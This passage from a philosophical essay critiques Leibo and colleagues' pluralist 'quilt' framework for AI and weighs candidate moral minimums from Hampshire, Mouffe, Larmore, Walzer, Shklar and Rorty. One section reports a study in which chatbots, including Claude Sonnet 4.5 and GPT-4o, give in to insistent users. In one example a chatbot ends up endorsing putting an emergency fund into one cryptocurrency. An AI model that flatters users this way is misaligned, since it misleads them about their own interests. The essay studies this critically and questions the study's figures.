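Leibo and colleagues also posted the quilt paper on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk. One commenter found the paper's emphasis on cooperation attractive but couldn't reconcile it with the belief that "some things are just moral atrocities full stop". If a community considers an atrocity essential to its culture, the commenter would push back rather than seek a compromise. The commenter preferred Holden Karnofsky's "future-proof ethics", an approach to moral progress based on a few systematic principles, including concern for every being that can feel.

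The objection goes further than the three cases. A critic of discriminatory letting might accept a compromise, such as a gradual change in the law. The commenter thinks that for some practices, any compromise is itself wrong, even if it keeps the peace.

Leibo and his co-authors didn't answer this comment directly. In replies to several other comments in the discussion, they defended their view that social norms shape people's preferences and denied that the theory was only about polite chatbots.

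The quilt paper contains material for a reply, since Leibo and colleagues deny in it that "anything goes". They write that frameworks for living together often rely on condemning certain extreme acts, such as war crimes. In their view, people in particular political systems, such as liberal democracies, defend these condemnations for practical reasons, to protect pluralism and keep coexistence from breaking down. They don't regard the condemnations as timeless truths.

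This reply works for many atrocities. A community that massacres its neighbours is destroying the coexistence the framework is meant to protect, so its neighbours don't owe it a compromise. The reply is weaker when the victims belong to the community that harms them. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues mention child marriage as a harmful norm that people have organized to change. Suppose a self-contained community marries off girls of twelve, its members accept this, and outsiders don't care enough to fight about it. The practice doesn't threaten pluralism, but an attempt to stop it might cause a serious conflict. If the only reason to condemn extreme acts is that they endanger coexistence, there is no reason to condemn this practice.

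The federal enforcement of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated public schools, is a better example for the paper, which counts such coercion among the mechanisms that let people live together. In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, and said he was doing so to prevent violence. President Eisenhower eventually sent in the army to escort them to class. The school board then asked the courts to let it postpone desegregation because of the turmoil. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court refused, holding that officials could not keep order by taking away Black children's constitutional rights.

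Leibo and colleagues are willing to count soldiers at a school door as part of how a society holds together. Using their framework therefore doesn't require favoring whatever is calm, and it would be unfair to accuse them of putting peace above everything else.

But the example doesn't explain why the soldiers should have been on the students' side. State governments had used coercion to maintain segregation for decades, and that order was stable too. The description "a mechanism of coexistence" fits both the governor's troops and the president's. We could distinguish them on the grounds that Eisenhower was upholding a court ruling, which is consistent with the system that preserves institutions. But before 1954 the Supreme Court allowed segregated schools, so the same system would have upheld those for more than half a century.

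A defender might say instead that segregation was bound to produce conflict eventually, so ending it served peace in the long run. Perhaps it did, though many people lived their whole lives under Jim Crow. This argument also makes the students' claim depend on a forecast. If someone had shown that segregation could last peacefully for another two hundred years, most people today, surely including the authors, would think it more urgent to end it. The better reason for escorting the students to class is that they had as much right to be there as anyone else, which is a premise about equality that can override the desire for calm.

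### Stability as a legal duty

China has made social stability a legal duty for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, or that undermines national unity and social stability. The same article prohibits promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, and requires companies to take measures against discrimination.

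The measures list violence and terrorism separately, so "social stability" presumably covers something more. They don't define the term, which leaves officials to decide whether a chatbot that helps workers plan a strike, for example, undermines stability.

A later technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), turned these duties into tests. Companies must keep a set of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A model therefore can't pass by avoiding every political question.

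The Chinese rules are not a fair example of the appropriateness framework in practice. They give the state most of the authority over AI, while Leibo and colleagues want many overlapping bodies to share it. Leibo and colleagues also say that silencing political discussion can do long-run damage. But their objections come from their commitments to flourishing and divided power, so someone who cared only about stability could find little to object to in the Interim Measures.

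### Keeping disagreement visible

An AI system can also suppress disagreement without any government rule, by agreeing with its users. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that this tendency to agree undermines attempts to make AI reflect a range of values. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a conservative in one conversation and a socialist in the next. Its answers together represent both views, but neither user has encountered any disagreement.

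Vishwarupe and colleagues think a chatbot should do three things when values are in dispute, which they call scoping, signalling and repair. Scoping means saying that the view it is expressing is only one of several or has limits. Signalling means pointing out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. Repair means changing its position only in response to reasons, never because the user is annoyed.

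The proposal is relevant to who is harmed by avoiding conflict, because the person who would object is often absent from the conversation. If the letting agent tells a chatbot that minority families are happier on their own streets, the chatbot can avoid friction with the agent by agreeing, but this harms the family. Mentioning the family's likely objection would make the conversation less pleasant but the decision fairer. But a chatbot that follows local norms might keep quiet in a community where contradicting people is rude.

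This argument doesn't depend on the experiment in the same paper, which is just as well, because the data are weak. The researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim, gets an answer, and then insists without offering any new reason. In one example, a user wants to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns against it, the user complains that it is being too cautious, and the chatbot endorses the plan. Coders scored each second answer using the formula

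$$\text{score} = S \times G \times R$$

where $S$ is 1 if the answer includes scoping and 0 if not, $G$ is the same for signalling, and $R$ runs from 0 for giving in to pressure up to 1 for holding firm with a justification or changing position for a good reason. The cryptocurrency answer scores 0 on all three.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of conversations, and its average score was 0.21. When it changed its position, the coders thought it had a good reason 18 per cent of the time and had given in 49 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81 per cent and scored 0.14. Both models did best where they could check the user's claim against facts, and worst on personal relationships.

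These numbers warrant caution. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't always a mistake. The coders also had to record ambiguous cases as giving in, which probably makes that figure too high. More seriously, the score multiplies the three parts, so it can't be higher than $S$. Only 11.6 per cent of Claude's second answers included scoping, so its average score should have been 0.116 at most. Unless the researchers left many conversations out of the average, the reported 0.21 can't be right. The study may still be correct that chatbots often give in to insistent users, as earlier research also found, but its figures are weak evidence of how often they do.

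Vishwarupe and colleagues say that the argument itself rests on a value judgement that disagreement deserves to be visible. They also admit that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason for changing one's mind. Their coders had to quote specific words from the chatbot's answer before recording a change as principled. The researchers worry that this favours people with academic habits of argument, and that a chatbot which deferred to an Indigenous community's oral tradition might be marked down for giving in.

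## What would an openly stated minimum of values contain?

The three cases also involved values such as equality and truthfulness, so wanting calm was not enough to settle any of them. If the appropriateness framework needs values like these, Leibo and his co-authors could write some down. The list would have to be short, because the framework is for people with lasting disagreements, who can hardly be expected to start by accepting a complete moral code. Such a list would be a thin normative core, which is a small, openly stated set of values on which a framework rests.

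Leibo and colleagues' quilt paper cites several people who proposed a minimum of values. It cites Stuart Hampshire and Chantal Mouffe on how societies manage disagreement, Michael Walzer for the distinction between thick and thin morality, and Richard Rorty for the image of the quilt. All four openly defended values of their own. Judith Shklar, whose view of cruelty Rorty adopted, and Charles Larmore, who worked on the same problem as Rawls, offer two more candidates for the minimum.

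### Rules for disagreeing

The most minimal candidate is non-violence alone, meaning that groups should settle their disagreements without attacking each other. Leibo and colleagues come close to this when they credit courts, legislatures and habits of compromise with managing disagreement "non-violently". The case for it is the most defensible part of Hobbes's argument, that nearly everyone has reason to avoid a general collapse into violence. The rule forbids massacres, riots and assassinations, and helping anyone carry them out.

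Even this principle has to be made more specific. Courts can enforce their rulings only because police or bailiffs will use force if necessary, so the principle has to allow lawful force, and somebody has to decide which force is lawful. The principle could also be either a rule or a target. Someone who follows it as a rule doesn't attack people or help others do so, and can join a peaceful march whatever the police do in response. Treating it as a target means trying to reduce the total amount of violence, like the system that would have advised against the Birmingham march. The rule is more attractive because, unlike that system, it doesn't reward threats.

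Some people could still reasonably reject the rule. The Helots, for example, had no court to go to, and a principle that forbade them to revolt but treated the Spartans' force as lawful would have favoured the Spartans.

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire asked for slightly more. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he argued that people will always dispute what a just outcome is but can accept the procedural rule of hearing both sides, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem*. The hearings can differ from place to place. Philosophy Now's *Sir Stuart Hampshire* describes him as relying on procedures already familiar in a particular place.

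According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Hampshire thought that even dictators must listen to their generals and admirals to achieve their own ends, and that hearing the other side is "a universal feature of political life, and a good one". He also compared public argument to private thought. Times Higher Education's *Just when you thought democratic socialism was buried, a theory of justice* explains that, for Hampshire, people become more coherent partly by absorbing the better procedures for settling disputes that they see around them. Abramovich (2019), in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, finds a more negative justification in Hampshire's work, that fair procedures help people avoid great evils. Hampshire had some idea of such evils from interrogating senior Nazis as a British intelligence officer.

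"Universal" is a descriptive claim here and "good" is a normative one. The example of the dictator supports only the first, and only partly, because a dictator who listens to generals and admirals needn't listen to prisoners. Similarly, people can weigh every consideration in their own heads without thinking that they owe their enemies a hearing. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* discusses how to justify the principle. A natural answer, and a good one, is that everyone involved deserves an equal chance to speak. But that answer is a premise about equality, so the principle isn't quite as minimal as it looks.

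Hampshire's principle forbids convicting people without letting them defend themselves, and making laws for people who have no way to object. It doesn't guarantee that anyone who gets a hearing will win. An inquisitor who thinks heresy endangers souls would reject it. People who have already had plenty of hearings might reject it too, and they are easier to sympathize with. The Birmingham campaigners, for example, negotiated with the merchants, but most of the signs stayed up.

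### What opponents have to share

Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks no procedure is neutral. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she writes that "Procedures always involve substantial ethical commitments". She is arguing against the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but her point applies to Hampshire too. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she holds that people can't use a set of procedures unless they already agree in many of their judgments. A rule to hear both sides, for example, works only if people agree about who can be a side. In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled that Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom, had no right to sue in a federal court because he was Black and therefore could not be a citizen.

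Mouffe makes her own proposal in an earlier version of the article (1999), which is the one the quilt paper cites. She distinguishes enemies, whom people try to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas they fight without questioning their right to defend them. Adversaries share an adherence to "the ethico-political principles of democracy", which the 2000 version identifies as liberty and equality. They disagree about what these principles mean, and no amount of rational discussion will settle it. She calls this a "conflictual consensus". For example, a socialist and a free-market liberal can both sincerely say they believe in equality and still oppose each other throughout their careers over what it means.

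Mouffe argues that conflict is permanent because every "us" requires a "them" and every consensus excludes somebody, so politics can tame hostility but never remove it. If parties don't offer a real choice, she expects people to fight instead over fixed identities and moral values that they refuse to negotiate. She makes this last claim, which is empirical, rather too confidently. In the 2000 version, she calls the growth of religious, moral and ethnic fundamentalism a direct consequence of a lack of democracy, though it surely has other causes.

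Mouffe's principle forbids suppressing conflict by imposing an authoritarian order, so it protects the dissident who wants a chatbot to discuss politics. She agrees with Leibo and colleagues that people will never reach a rational consensus, but she thinks a pluralist democracy requires allegiance to certain values. She also warns that people who emphasise only the differences between groups can fail to notice that some of those differences are relations of subordination. For example, a town with separate streets for its majority and minority might look like two patches of a quilt even if the majority subordinates the minority.

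People who believe in inherited rank or religious rule could reject liberty and equality, and some of them live peacefully alongside everyone else. Mouffe writes openly in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, a later piece for the magazine Electra, that those who reject the conflictual consensus can't take part in the struggle between adversaries, and that the category of enemy still applies to them. That leaves open what anyone should do about them.

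In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, the American philosopher Larmore (1999) asks why people should look for common principles at all. He starts from much the same observation as Leibo and colleagues, that reasonable people keep disagreeing about how to live and often disagree more the longer they talk. A state still has to make rules for them and back the rules with force. Larmore objects to seeking compliance by force alone, though not to force itself, since no state could exist without it. People can think and act on reasons. A threat relies on this ability, because the person has to see a good reason to be afraid, but uses it only to get obedience. Respect for persons therefore requires that coercive rules be as justifiable to those who must obey them as to those who impose them.

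Larmore is the most explicit of these thinkers about starting from a moral premise. On his view, respect "is what impels us to look for common ground at all", and it binds citizens whether or not they choose it. Its political importance doesn't depend on people happening to share it. He asks which rules would be accepted by people who are reasonable and committed to equal respect, so a persecutor can't veto a rule by refusing it. Larmore thus gives an openly moral answer to the critics who asked Rawls what entitled him to limit the question to reasonable people.

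Pragmatists won't like the idea of a moral authority that people didn't create. But Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, grants that people came to believe in equal dignity through a history that could have gone differently. He thinks this is no reason to doubt the belief or to limit it to one society. A pragmatist could adopt his principle without his account of its authority. That principle would supply the premise that Leibo and colleagues need for their complaint about coercion.

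The principle forbids a state to punish heresy for reasons that only believers could accept. A believer could reply that saving people from damnation matters more than giving them reasons they would recognise. A less radical difficulty is that people who all accept equal respect may disagree about what it requires. Nagel points out in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* that political opponents differ over "what kind of equal respect or consideration we owe each other". Larmore adds in a footnote that respect can't explain why people regard themselves as one political community. He thinks this sense of community comes from a shared history, especially the memory of past attempts to impose a faith. The users of a chatbot available in a hundred countries don't share such a history.

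### Evils to avoid

People who can't agree on what equality requires may still agree on some things that nobody should do. Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) by recalling a television picture of people marching in Prague in 1989, some with signs saying "Truth" and others "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, though he knew little about their political culture. They wanted officials to stop lying, and they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the party elite. He might have disagreed with them about how to distribute health care.

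Walzer suggests that a moral minimum would probably consist of prohibitions on murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. He argues that these prohibitions recur in many thick moralities, so people can recognise them in one another's protests. He also thought the marchers he describes deserved support, so he is endorsing the shared prohibitions as well as describing them.

His list is easy to accept because hardly anybody claims to favour oppression. Slaveholders could accept it too, as long as they denied that slavery was oppression. Other disputes about how to apply the list are more respectable. A government might argue that it may deceive the public about a military operation, and people disagree about whether long solitary confinement is torture.

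In *Putting Cruelty First*, Shklar (1982), a political theorist at Harvard, considers ranking cruelty above all other evils. She defines cruelty as wilfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. She works out what the ranking involves through the French writers Montaigne and Montesquieu. Montaigne lived through the French wars of religion and found cruelty instantly revolting. Both men thought the Spanish conquest of the Americas showed how easily people could commit atrocities while professing a religion of love. Montaigne asked what a ruler's victims should do, whereas Machiavelli had asked whether a ruler does better by being cruel or lenient.

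Shklar's essay opens with a Catholic friend who asked, with some irritation, why liberals must bring everything down to cruelty. He defended political freedom and thought cruelty was a dreadful vice. But he believed that sins are offences against God and that pride is the worst of them, so he couldn't put cruelty first. His objection shows that someone can fully share a value and still disagree about how high it ranks. Shklar doesn't tell her readers to put cruelty first, and she ends by asking how many people besides Montaigne would really accept all the consequences of doing so.

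By the time she wrote "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), she was recommending it, at least for politics. *Complacent and Conservative* (Hall, 2023) explains that she wanted the prohibition of cruelty to be the "basic norm" of liberal practice, except where cruelty prevents greater cruelty. She had widened her definition of cruelty to include emotional pain, as a secondary matter. Her main reason was that political power always allows some people to frighten others, and that when governments abuse it, the poor and weak usually suffer most. *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi, 2026) also reads her as mainly concerned with what the powerful do to the weak. *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* (Kaufmann) quotes her describing cruelty and fear as an evil that "all of us know and would avoid if only we could", a description her Catholic friend could have accepted.

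One of the drawbacks Shklar found in Montaigne's position is relevant to the dispute about stability. He thought most laws and customs were contemptible but that changing them would probably make things worse, so he settled for "a decent, but not excessive, loyalty to the existing order". Critics on the left, such as Samuel Moyn, accuse Shklar of a similar complacency. Hall replies that anyone who looks at politics from the position of the weak will find much to condemn in existing institutions. He seems right about a case like segregation, which depended on police beatings and the threat of lynching. The critics have a stronger point about unfair customs that persist without intimidation.

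Rorty took up Shklar's idea in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), where he describes liberals as people who think that cruelty is the worst thing we do. He counted humiliation as cruelty, which greatly extends what the principle forbids. He also denied that the principle had any non-circular justification. In his view, people become less cruel mainly by learning to notice other people's pain, often through novels and journalism, and to see strangers as "one of us". So Rorty, who gave the quilt paper its central image, saw no conflict between being a pragmatist and stating a value openly. Someone who thinks mockery is worth tolerating for the sake of free speech could reasonably reject the part about humiliation.

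### The three cases again

A principle decides a case if it gives a clear reason to act one way instead of another. If it merely permits something, people still have to decide whether to do it.

| Principle | A discriminatory letting custom | A peaceful march that defies an injunction | A forum's Holocaust-denying chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | No: it permits the custom while nobody attacks anyone | No: it permits both helping and refusing | No, unless the chatbot incites attacks |
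| Hear the other side | Partly: the family must get a hearing but may lose | Partly: it faults the injunction but also favours going to court | Partly: survivors must get a hearing, and so must the forum |
| No murder, deceit, torture, oppression or tyranny | Only if the custom counts as oppression | Yes, in favour: the marchers are resisting oppression | Only against people who know that the denial is false |
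| Liberty and equality, with disputed meanings | Partly: it counts against the custom, but "separate but equal" remains arguable | Yes, in favour: open conflict is legitimate | Partly: it withdraws protection from a forum that rejects equality |
| No physical cruelty | No, unless neighbours attack the family | Partly: it condemns the police but doesn't say whether to march | No, unless the chatbot encourages attacks |
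| No cruelty or humiliation | Yes, against | Yes, in favour: segregation humiliates people | Yes, against |
| Equal respect in the use of force | Yes, against a law; less clearly against a private custom | Yes, against segregation laws; less clearly against the injunction | No: it may permit a ban but doesn't require one |

Some of these answers are debatable. For example, the judge who issued the Birmingham injunction had heard only the city's side, which Hampshire's principle forbids. But the principle also supports the Supreme Court's view that the marchers should have gone to court before marching.

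The Louisville ordinance also shows how much people who claim to accept equality can disagree about what it means. Because the ordinance restricted both races, its defenders could say that it treated everyone alike. Mouffe would presumably call it a relation of subordination, and she would be right. But her judgment reflects one side's interpretation of equality, and her theory predicts that the two sides will keep fighting about what equality means.

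The principle of avoiding cruelty might even work against the family looking for a home, if a letting chatbot steered them away from hostile neighbours to spare them pain. That would be a poor reading of Shklar, who wanted to restrain people with power, but the principle alone doesn't rule it out. The family's complaint is about injustice. In *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear*, Douglass (2023) disputes the view that Shklar's later book *The Faces of Injustice* just applies the principle about cruelty, so Shklar may also have thought that injustice needed separate treatment.

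Larmore's principle is about coercion, so it works better for laws than for conversation. It rules out the segregation laws, which Alabama imposed on Black people while keeping most of them from voting. How it applies to the injunction is less clear, because Larmore applies it mainly to basic constitutional principles and lets less demanding rules govern ordinary decisions. The chatbot doesn't force anyone to do anything, so the principle becomes relevant only when somebody proposes a ban, and the test is then whether they could justify the ban to the forum's members.

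### Fewer demands, less guidance

The table suggests that the more widely a minimum appeals, the less it helps to decide cases. Bare non-violence has the widest appeal but settles none of the three. Equality excludes some peaceful communities but at least counts against the letting custom. Gomez Ramos (2018) similarly argues, in discussing Shklar, that rejecting cruelty is too little to found a political theory on, though no theory of individual freedom should overlook it.

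Some notation makes the reason clearer. Let $C$ be a core, $A(C)$ the people who accept every principle in it, and $D(C)$ the cases it decides. Now add one or more principles to get a longer core, $C'$. Usually,

$$A(C') \subseteq A(C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(C) \subseteq D(C')$$

The first part means that everyone who accepts the longer list also accepts the shorter one, so adding a principle can reduce the number of supporters but never increase it. The second means that the longer list is enough to decide every case the shorter one did, and perhaps some others. Suppose the core contains only non-violence. A religious community that gives women no say in its affairs but leaves its neighbours alone can accept it. If equality is added, that community can no longer accept the core, but the core now includes a reason to let the minority family live where it likes.

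The first part always holds, but the second fails if the principles conflict. Suppose the core contains only the principle of minimizing cruelty. In the letting case, the chatbot might then have to keep the family away from hostile neighbours. If the developers add equality, the chatbot also has a reason to show the family every home that it would show anyone else. The longer list gives conflicting instructions where the shorter one gave a clear, if bad, instruction. The developers can fix this by ranking equality above sparing people pain, but then people have to accept the ranking as well as the values, and Shklar's friend accepted the value but refused the ranking.

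We also can't use the trade-off to compare two lists when neither contains the other, as is the case for most of these candidates. Rorty's principle, unlike Larmore's, decides the chatbot case, but it is hard to say which more people would accept. So we can't simply arrange the principles from thin to thick and stop at the right point.

A further exception comes from how people word a principle. Politicians of almost every party in a liberal democracy would endorse "equal respect", because each of them can interpret it differently. If Nagel is right, much of that agreement will disappear once they have to apply it. "Don't help anyone torture a prisoner" also has very wide support, but it leaves far less to interpret, and a developer can build a chatbot that follows it. However, it covers few situations. The rule "Don't deny well-documented genocides" could likewise settle the third case,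 and many people outside the forum would probably accept it, but it would be useless to the letting agency. A core made of such rules could be both clear and widely acceptable, though it would need a new rule for nearly every new kind of case.

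## Does stating the values openly repair the framework?

If Leibo and his co-authors wrote down a short core of values, starting with step 5 of the reconstructed argument, the premise that peace is important enough to guide the design of AI, how much this would help would depend on whom they were addressing. They could make the concession conditional ("if you want coexistence, build AI this way"), local ("we, in this tradition, value coexistence"), or universal ("everyone has reason to value coexistence").

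### Whom the value binds

The conditional concession is the easiest to defend because, like an engineering handbook, it rests only on the factual steps. But it doesn't help anyone decide how much coexistence to give up for something else. The dissident who wants a chatbot to discuss politics presumably wants coexistence too, but cares more about free discussion. And once a company builds AI on the four principles to keep the peace, its commitment to coexistence is no longer conditional, and it owes people a defence of that value.

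Rorty made the local concession. In "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985), he accepted the label "ethnocentric," by which he meant dividing people into those to whom one must justify one's beliefs and everyone else. The first group shares enough of one's beliefs for a fruitful conversation. Leibo and colleagues already come close to this when they describe condemnations of war crimes as principles that people defend for practical reasons within particular political systems. A local concession would let them recommend something outright, at least to people who share the value, without claiming to have found a timeless truth.

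Stating the values openly doesn't settle what to tell people outside the tradition that holds them. A company in London or California can say that its tradition values coexistence, but its model may answer questions in countries whose people have never been part of that tradition. Rorty would have tried to persuade them by describing the advantages of living this way and hoping they joined in. That is fine for people who can say no, but a person whose welfare office relies on the model can't refuse it.

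The universal concession would apply to this person too, and it would offer the strongest justification for imposing a safeguard on a community that rejects it. But the concession fits badly with the theory. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues describe rationality as keeping to the standards of reasoning that a particular culture enforces. What counts as a reason therefore varies between cultures, and "everyone has reason to accept this" can only mean that each culture's own standards happen to support the same conclusion.

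Different cultures may share some values, probably including the need to avoid a general collapse into violence. Researchers could check this culture by culture instead of deducing it from what ideal reasoners would think. But the overlap is probably too small to include putting calm above political discussion.

The most defensible position probably combines all three, with a universal claim for a few prohibitions, a local one for commitments such as the concern about coercion, and a conditional one for most of the engineering advice.

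### Values inside factual claims

Values also enter the argument outside step 5. The evidence for the factual steps would include claims such as "this norm promotes stability", and whether such a claim is true may depend on a value judgment about what stability is.

Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls claims like this "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. For example, researchers can test "Unemployment reduces well-being" with data, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well.

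Whether the claim "This norm promotes stability" is mixed depends on the definition of stability. If stability only means that the norm persists, the claim is purely factual. If it means the absence of violent conflict, researchers have to decide whether to count police beatings, arrests of peaceful critics, or the avoidable deaths that Galtung called structural violence. If it means that institutions endure, researchers have to decide which institutions matter. The claim "This norm promotes flourishing" is mixed on any plausible definition of flourishing.

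Ernest Nagel thought scientists could keep their approval out of such claims. One natural way is to make the claims conditional: "If stability means few deaths in political violence, then this norm promotes stability." Alexandrova argues that this only moves the value judgment, because somebody still has to choose what comes after the "if". She considers three ways to choose it without making a value judgment.

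Scientists who take their definition of peace from the community they are studying still have to make a value judgment when people within that community disagree, because any way of settling the disagreement is one. In Birmingham in 1963, for example, a researcher would have heard one definition of peace from the eight clergymen and another from King.

Scientists could not instead report results for every definition of well-being, because there are too many. Some traditions, for example, identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Someone would have to decide which definitions were plausible enough to study.

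Finally, scientists could leave the values to philosophers or elected politicians. Alexandrova replies that value judgments come up throughout the research, not only at the beginning, and that scientists learn something about values by studying facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. Similarly, someone who has studied how people hide their opinions under a dictatorship may have good reason not to count their silence as peace.

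So Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science but guard against two dangers. "Inattention" is failing to notice one's own value judgments, as when a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" "Imposition" is building in a view of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject.

She proposes three rules. Researchers should make the value judgments in their methods explicit and acknowledge the alternatives. They should then check whether the result holds under every disputed definition. If it doesn't, they should choose the definition through public deliberation that includes the people the choice affects.

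The second rule separates some of the norms discussed so far:

| Norm | Does the practice persist? | Does it help institutions endure? | Does it reduce violent conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fishing rota at Alanya | Yes | Yes, the local cooperative | Yes, it largely replaced fighting |
| The Turkana norm of bravery | Probably | Unclear, since there is no central authority | No, it helps to supply raiders |
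| Silence about politics under a dictatorship | Yes, while people are afraid | Yes, those of the regime | Only if the regime's own violence doesn't count |

People who define stability differently can all agree that the fishing rota promotes it, so researchers can say that it does without choosing a definition. They can't do this with the norm of silence, because whether it reduces violence depends on whether arresting a critic counts as violence, and a minister and a prisoner would probably disagree about that.

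For cases like this, Alexandrova takes a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics as her model. Between 2010 and 2012, the office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The resulting measure combines happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with objective indicators such as life expectancy. For future cases, she suggests deliberative polls, in which a group hears from experts, discusses the options and tries to agree. The group would include scholars who study the concept, scientists who measure it, officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people those officials' policies are likely to affect. She admits that this is expensive and might not work.

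The statistics office dealt with disagreement largely by including as many items as it could. That is a sensible way to build a measure but less useful for making a decision. An index of stability could include both the absence of riots and the freedom to protest, but a chatbot that must either help with a march or refuse would also need a weight for each.

Alexandrova's rules therefore help more with step 4 than with step 5. They could produce a definition of stability that people trust, which would make it possible to test whether the four design principles promote it. They don't establish how important stability is. She also says that openness has limits even for definitions, since "merely having values in the open does not guard against imposition". Announcing a value shows that the developer has noticed it, but other people still have to live with it.

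### Turning the framework's criticism on itself

Leibo and colleagues argue against other people's short lists of values on the grounds that supposedly thin principles bring in thick assumptions, and that even "prevent human extinction" stops being neutral once anyone defines it precisely. Both arguments seem to apply to a list of their own.

One of the authors made the point more generally in the LessWrong discussion of Leibo and colleagues' paper. A commenter had objected that coherent extrapolated volition only means acting where human values are already coherent. The author replied that "coherent" here means coherent "as measured and understood by us, here and now", and that someone from another culture couldn't distinguish this from imposing coherence on them. The commenter could defend the abstract idea, but it has no effect until somebody puts it into practice, and every practical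 version has this problem.

Coexistence seems open to the same criticism. Another commenter asked whether the authors wanted "a global thin morality" that would let AI work in many cultures without raising conflict above an unacceptable level. Somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable, and the letting agent and the family looking for a home might disagree about that.

The best reply is that Leibo and colleagues object to principles that their designers present as neutral. Designers who call their list local and say where it comes from don't claim neutrality, so they haven't misled anyone. Some principles also involve fewer assumptions than others. "Don't help anyone bomb a mosque" needs much less interpretation than "help society flourish", even though both come from particular people in a particular place.

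This reply works for the local concession but not for a long universal list. Alignment researchers can also give the same reply. A team that publishes a few values, explains their history and doesn't claim that everyone would converge on them has done what Leibo and colleagues would be doing. Leibo and colleagues can still criticize people who claim neutrality, but they can no longer object to someone merely for writing a list.

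### Does agreement on procedures bring convergence back?

A related objection is that any core brings back the agreement the framework was meant to do without. If people have to accept courts, compromise and hearing both sides, they still seem to be converging, but on procedures instead of values.

This objection fails as a charge of inconsistency. The axiom of rational convergence is about what people would come to believe under ideal conditions, whereas going along with a procedure is something they do under actual conditions, and they can do it for different reasons. One person may accept a court's ruling because she thinks the court was fair and another because he is afraid of prison, and neither has to change their mind about the disputed issue.

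The objection is stronger when there is no established procedure. Courts and legislatures are old, and people accept them partly out of habit. No such habit exists for deciding what a language model may refuse to do, so somebody has to choose a procedure, and people who disagree about values are likely to disagree about that choice too. Leibo and colleagues themselves give the reason in the quilt paper, which is that some communities settle arguments by repeatable tests or logical deduction, and others by sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or communal deliberation.

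Even voting doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three communities use the same model. One has 60 million users and the other two have 20 million each. Everyone in the large community wants a certain safeguard, and everyone in the two small ones opposes it. If each person has a vote, the safeguard passes by 60 million to 40 million, but if each community has a vote, it fails by two to one. The first method treats individuals as equals and the second treats communities as equals. The communities can't use a vote to choose between the methods until they have decided how to count that vote.

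In practice, people stop this regress by starting from a procedure that enough of them will tolerate and changing it as they go. This is reasonable, and Leibo and colleagues would presumably recommend it. But whoever picks the starting procedure makes a choice of values. Alexandrova makes one too, since she claims that the outcome of a deliberation is legitimate at least among people who have had a hearing and "whose views are admissible in a democracy". A community that defers to its elders might not regard the result of a deliberative poll as legitimate.

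### How much difference from alignment is left?

Once Leibo and colleagues state a core of values, a critic might say they are doing value alignment with a shorter list. Some people who work on value alignment had already given up looking for one true ethics. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely, rather than to identify "true" moral principles. Gabriel, a philosopher who also works at Google DeepMind, starts from moral disagreement, as Leibo and colleagues do, but he names fairness as the goal.

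One method Gabriel considers is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their position in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that Gabriel would apply the veil to the principles for governing AI instead of to individual decisions. The public can examine a few principles more easily than a huge dataset of choices. In the letting case, people who didn't know whether they would belong to the majority or the minority would probably reject a chatbot that kept minority families off certain streets. The veil gives a clearer answer here than asking what would keep the town calm.

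But the veil also relies on what people would choose under artificial conditions, which makes it a little like the axiom that Leibo and colleagues reject. Gabriel can reply that he uses it to make the choice fair, not to discover a moral truth.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, move further toward the quilt paper's position. They argue that two popular alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are too incomplete to guide AI systems that work in many domains and affect many parties. They also object that both targets ignore the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people affected. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, and they expect these principles to vary with context.

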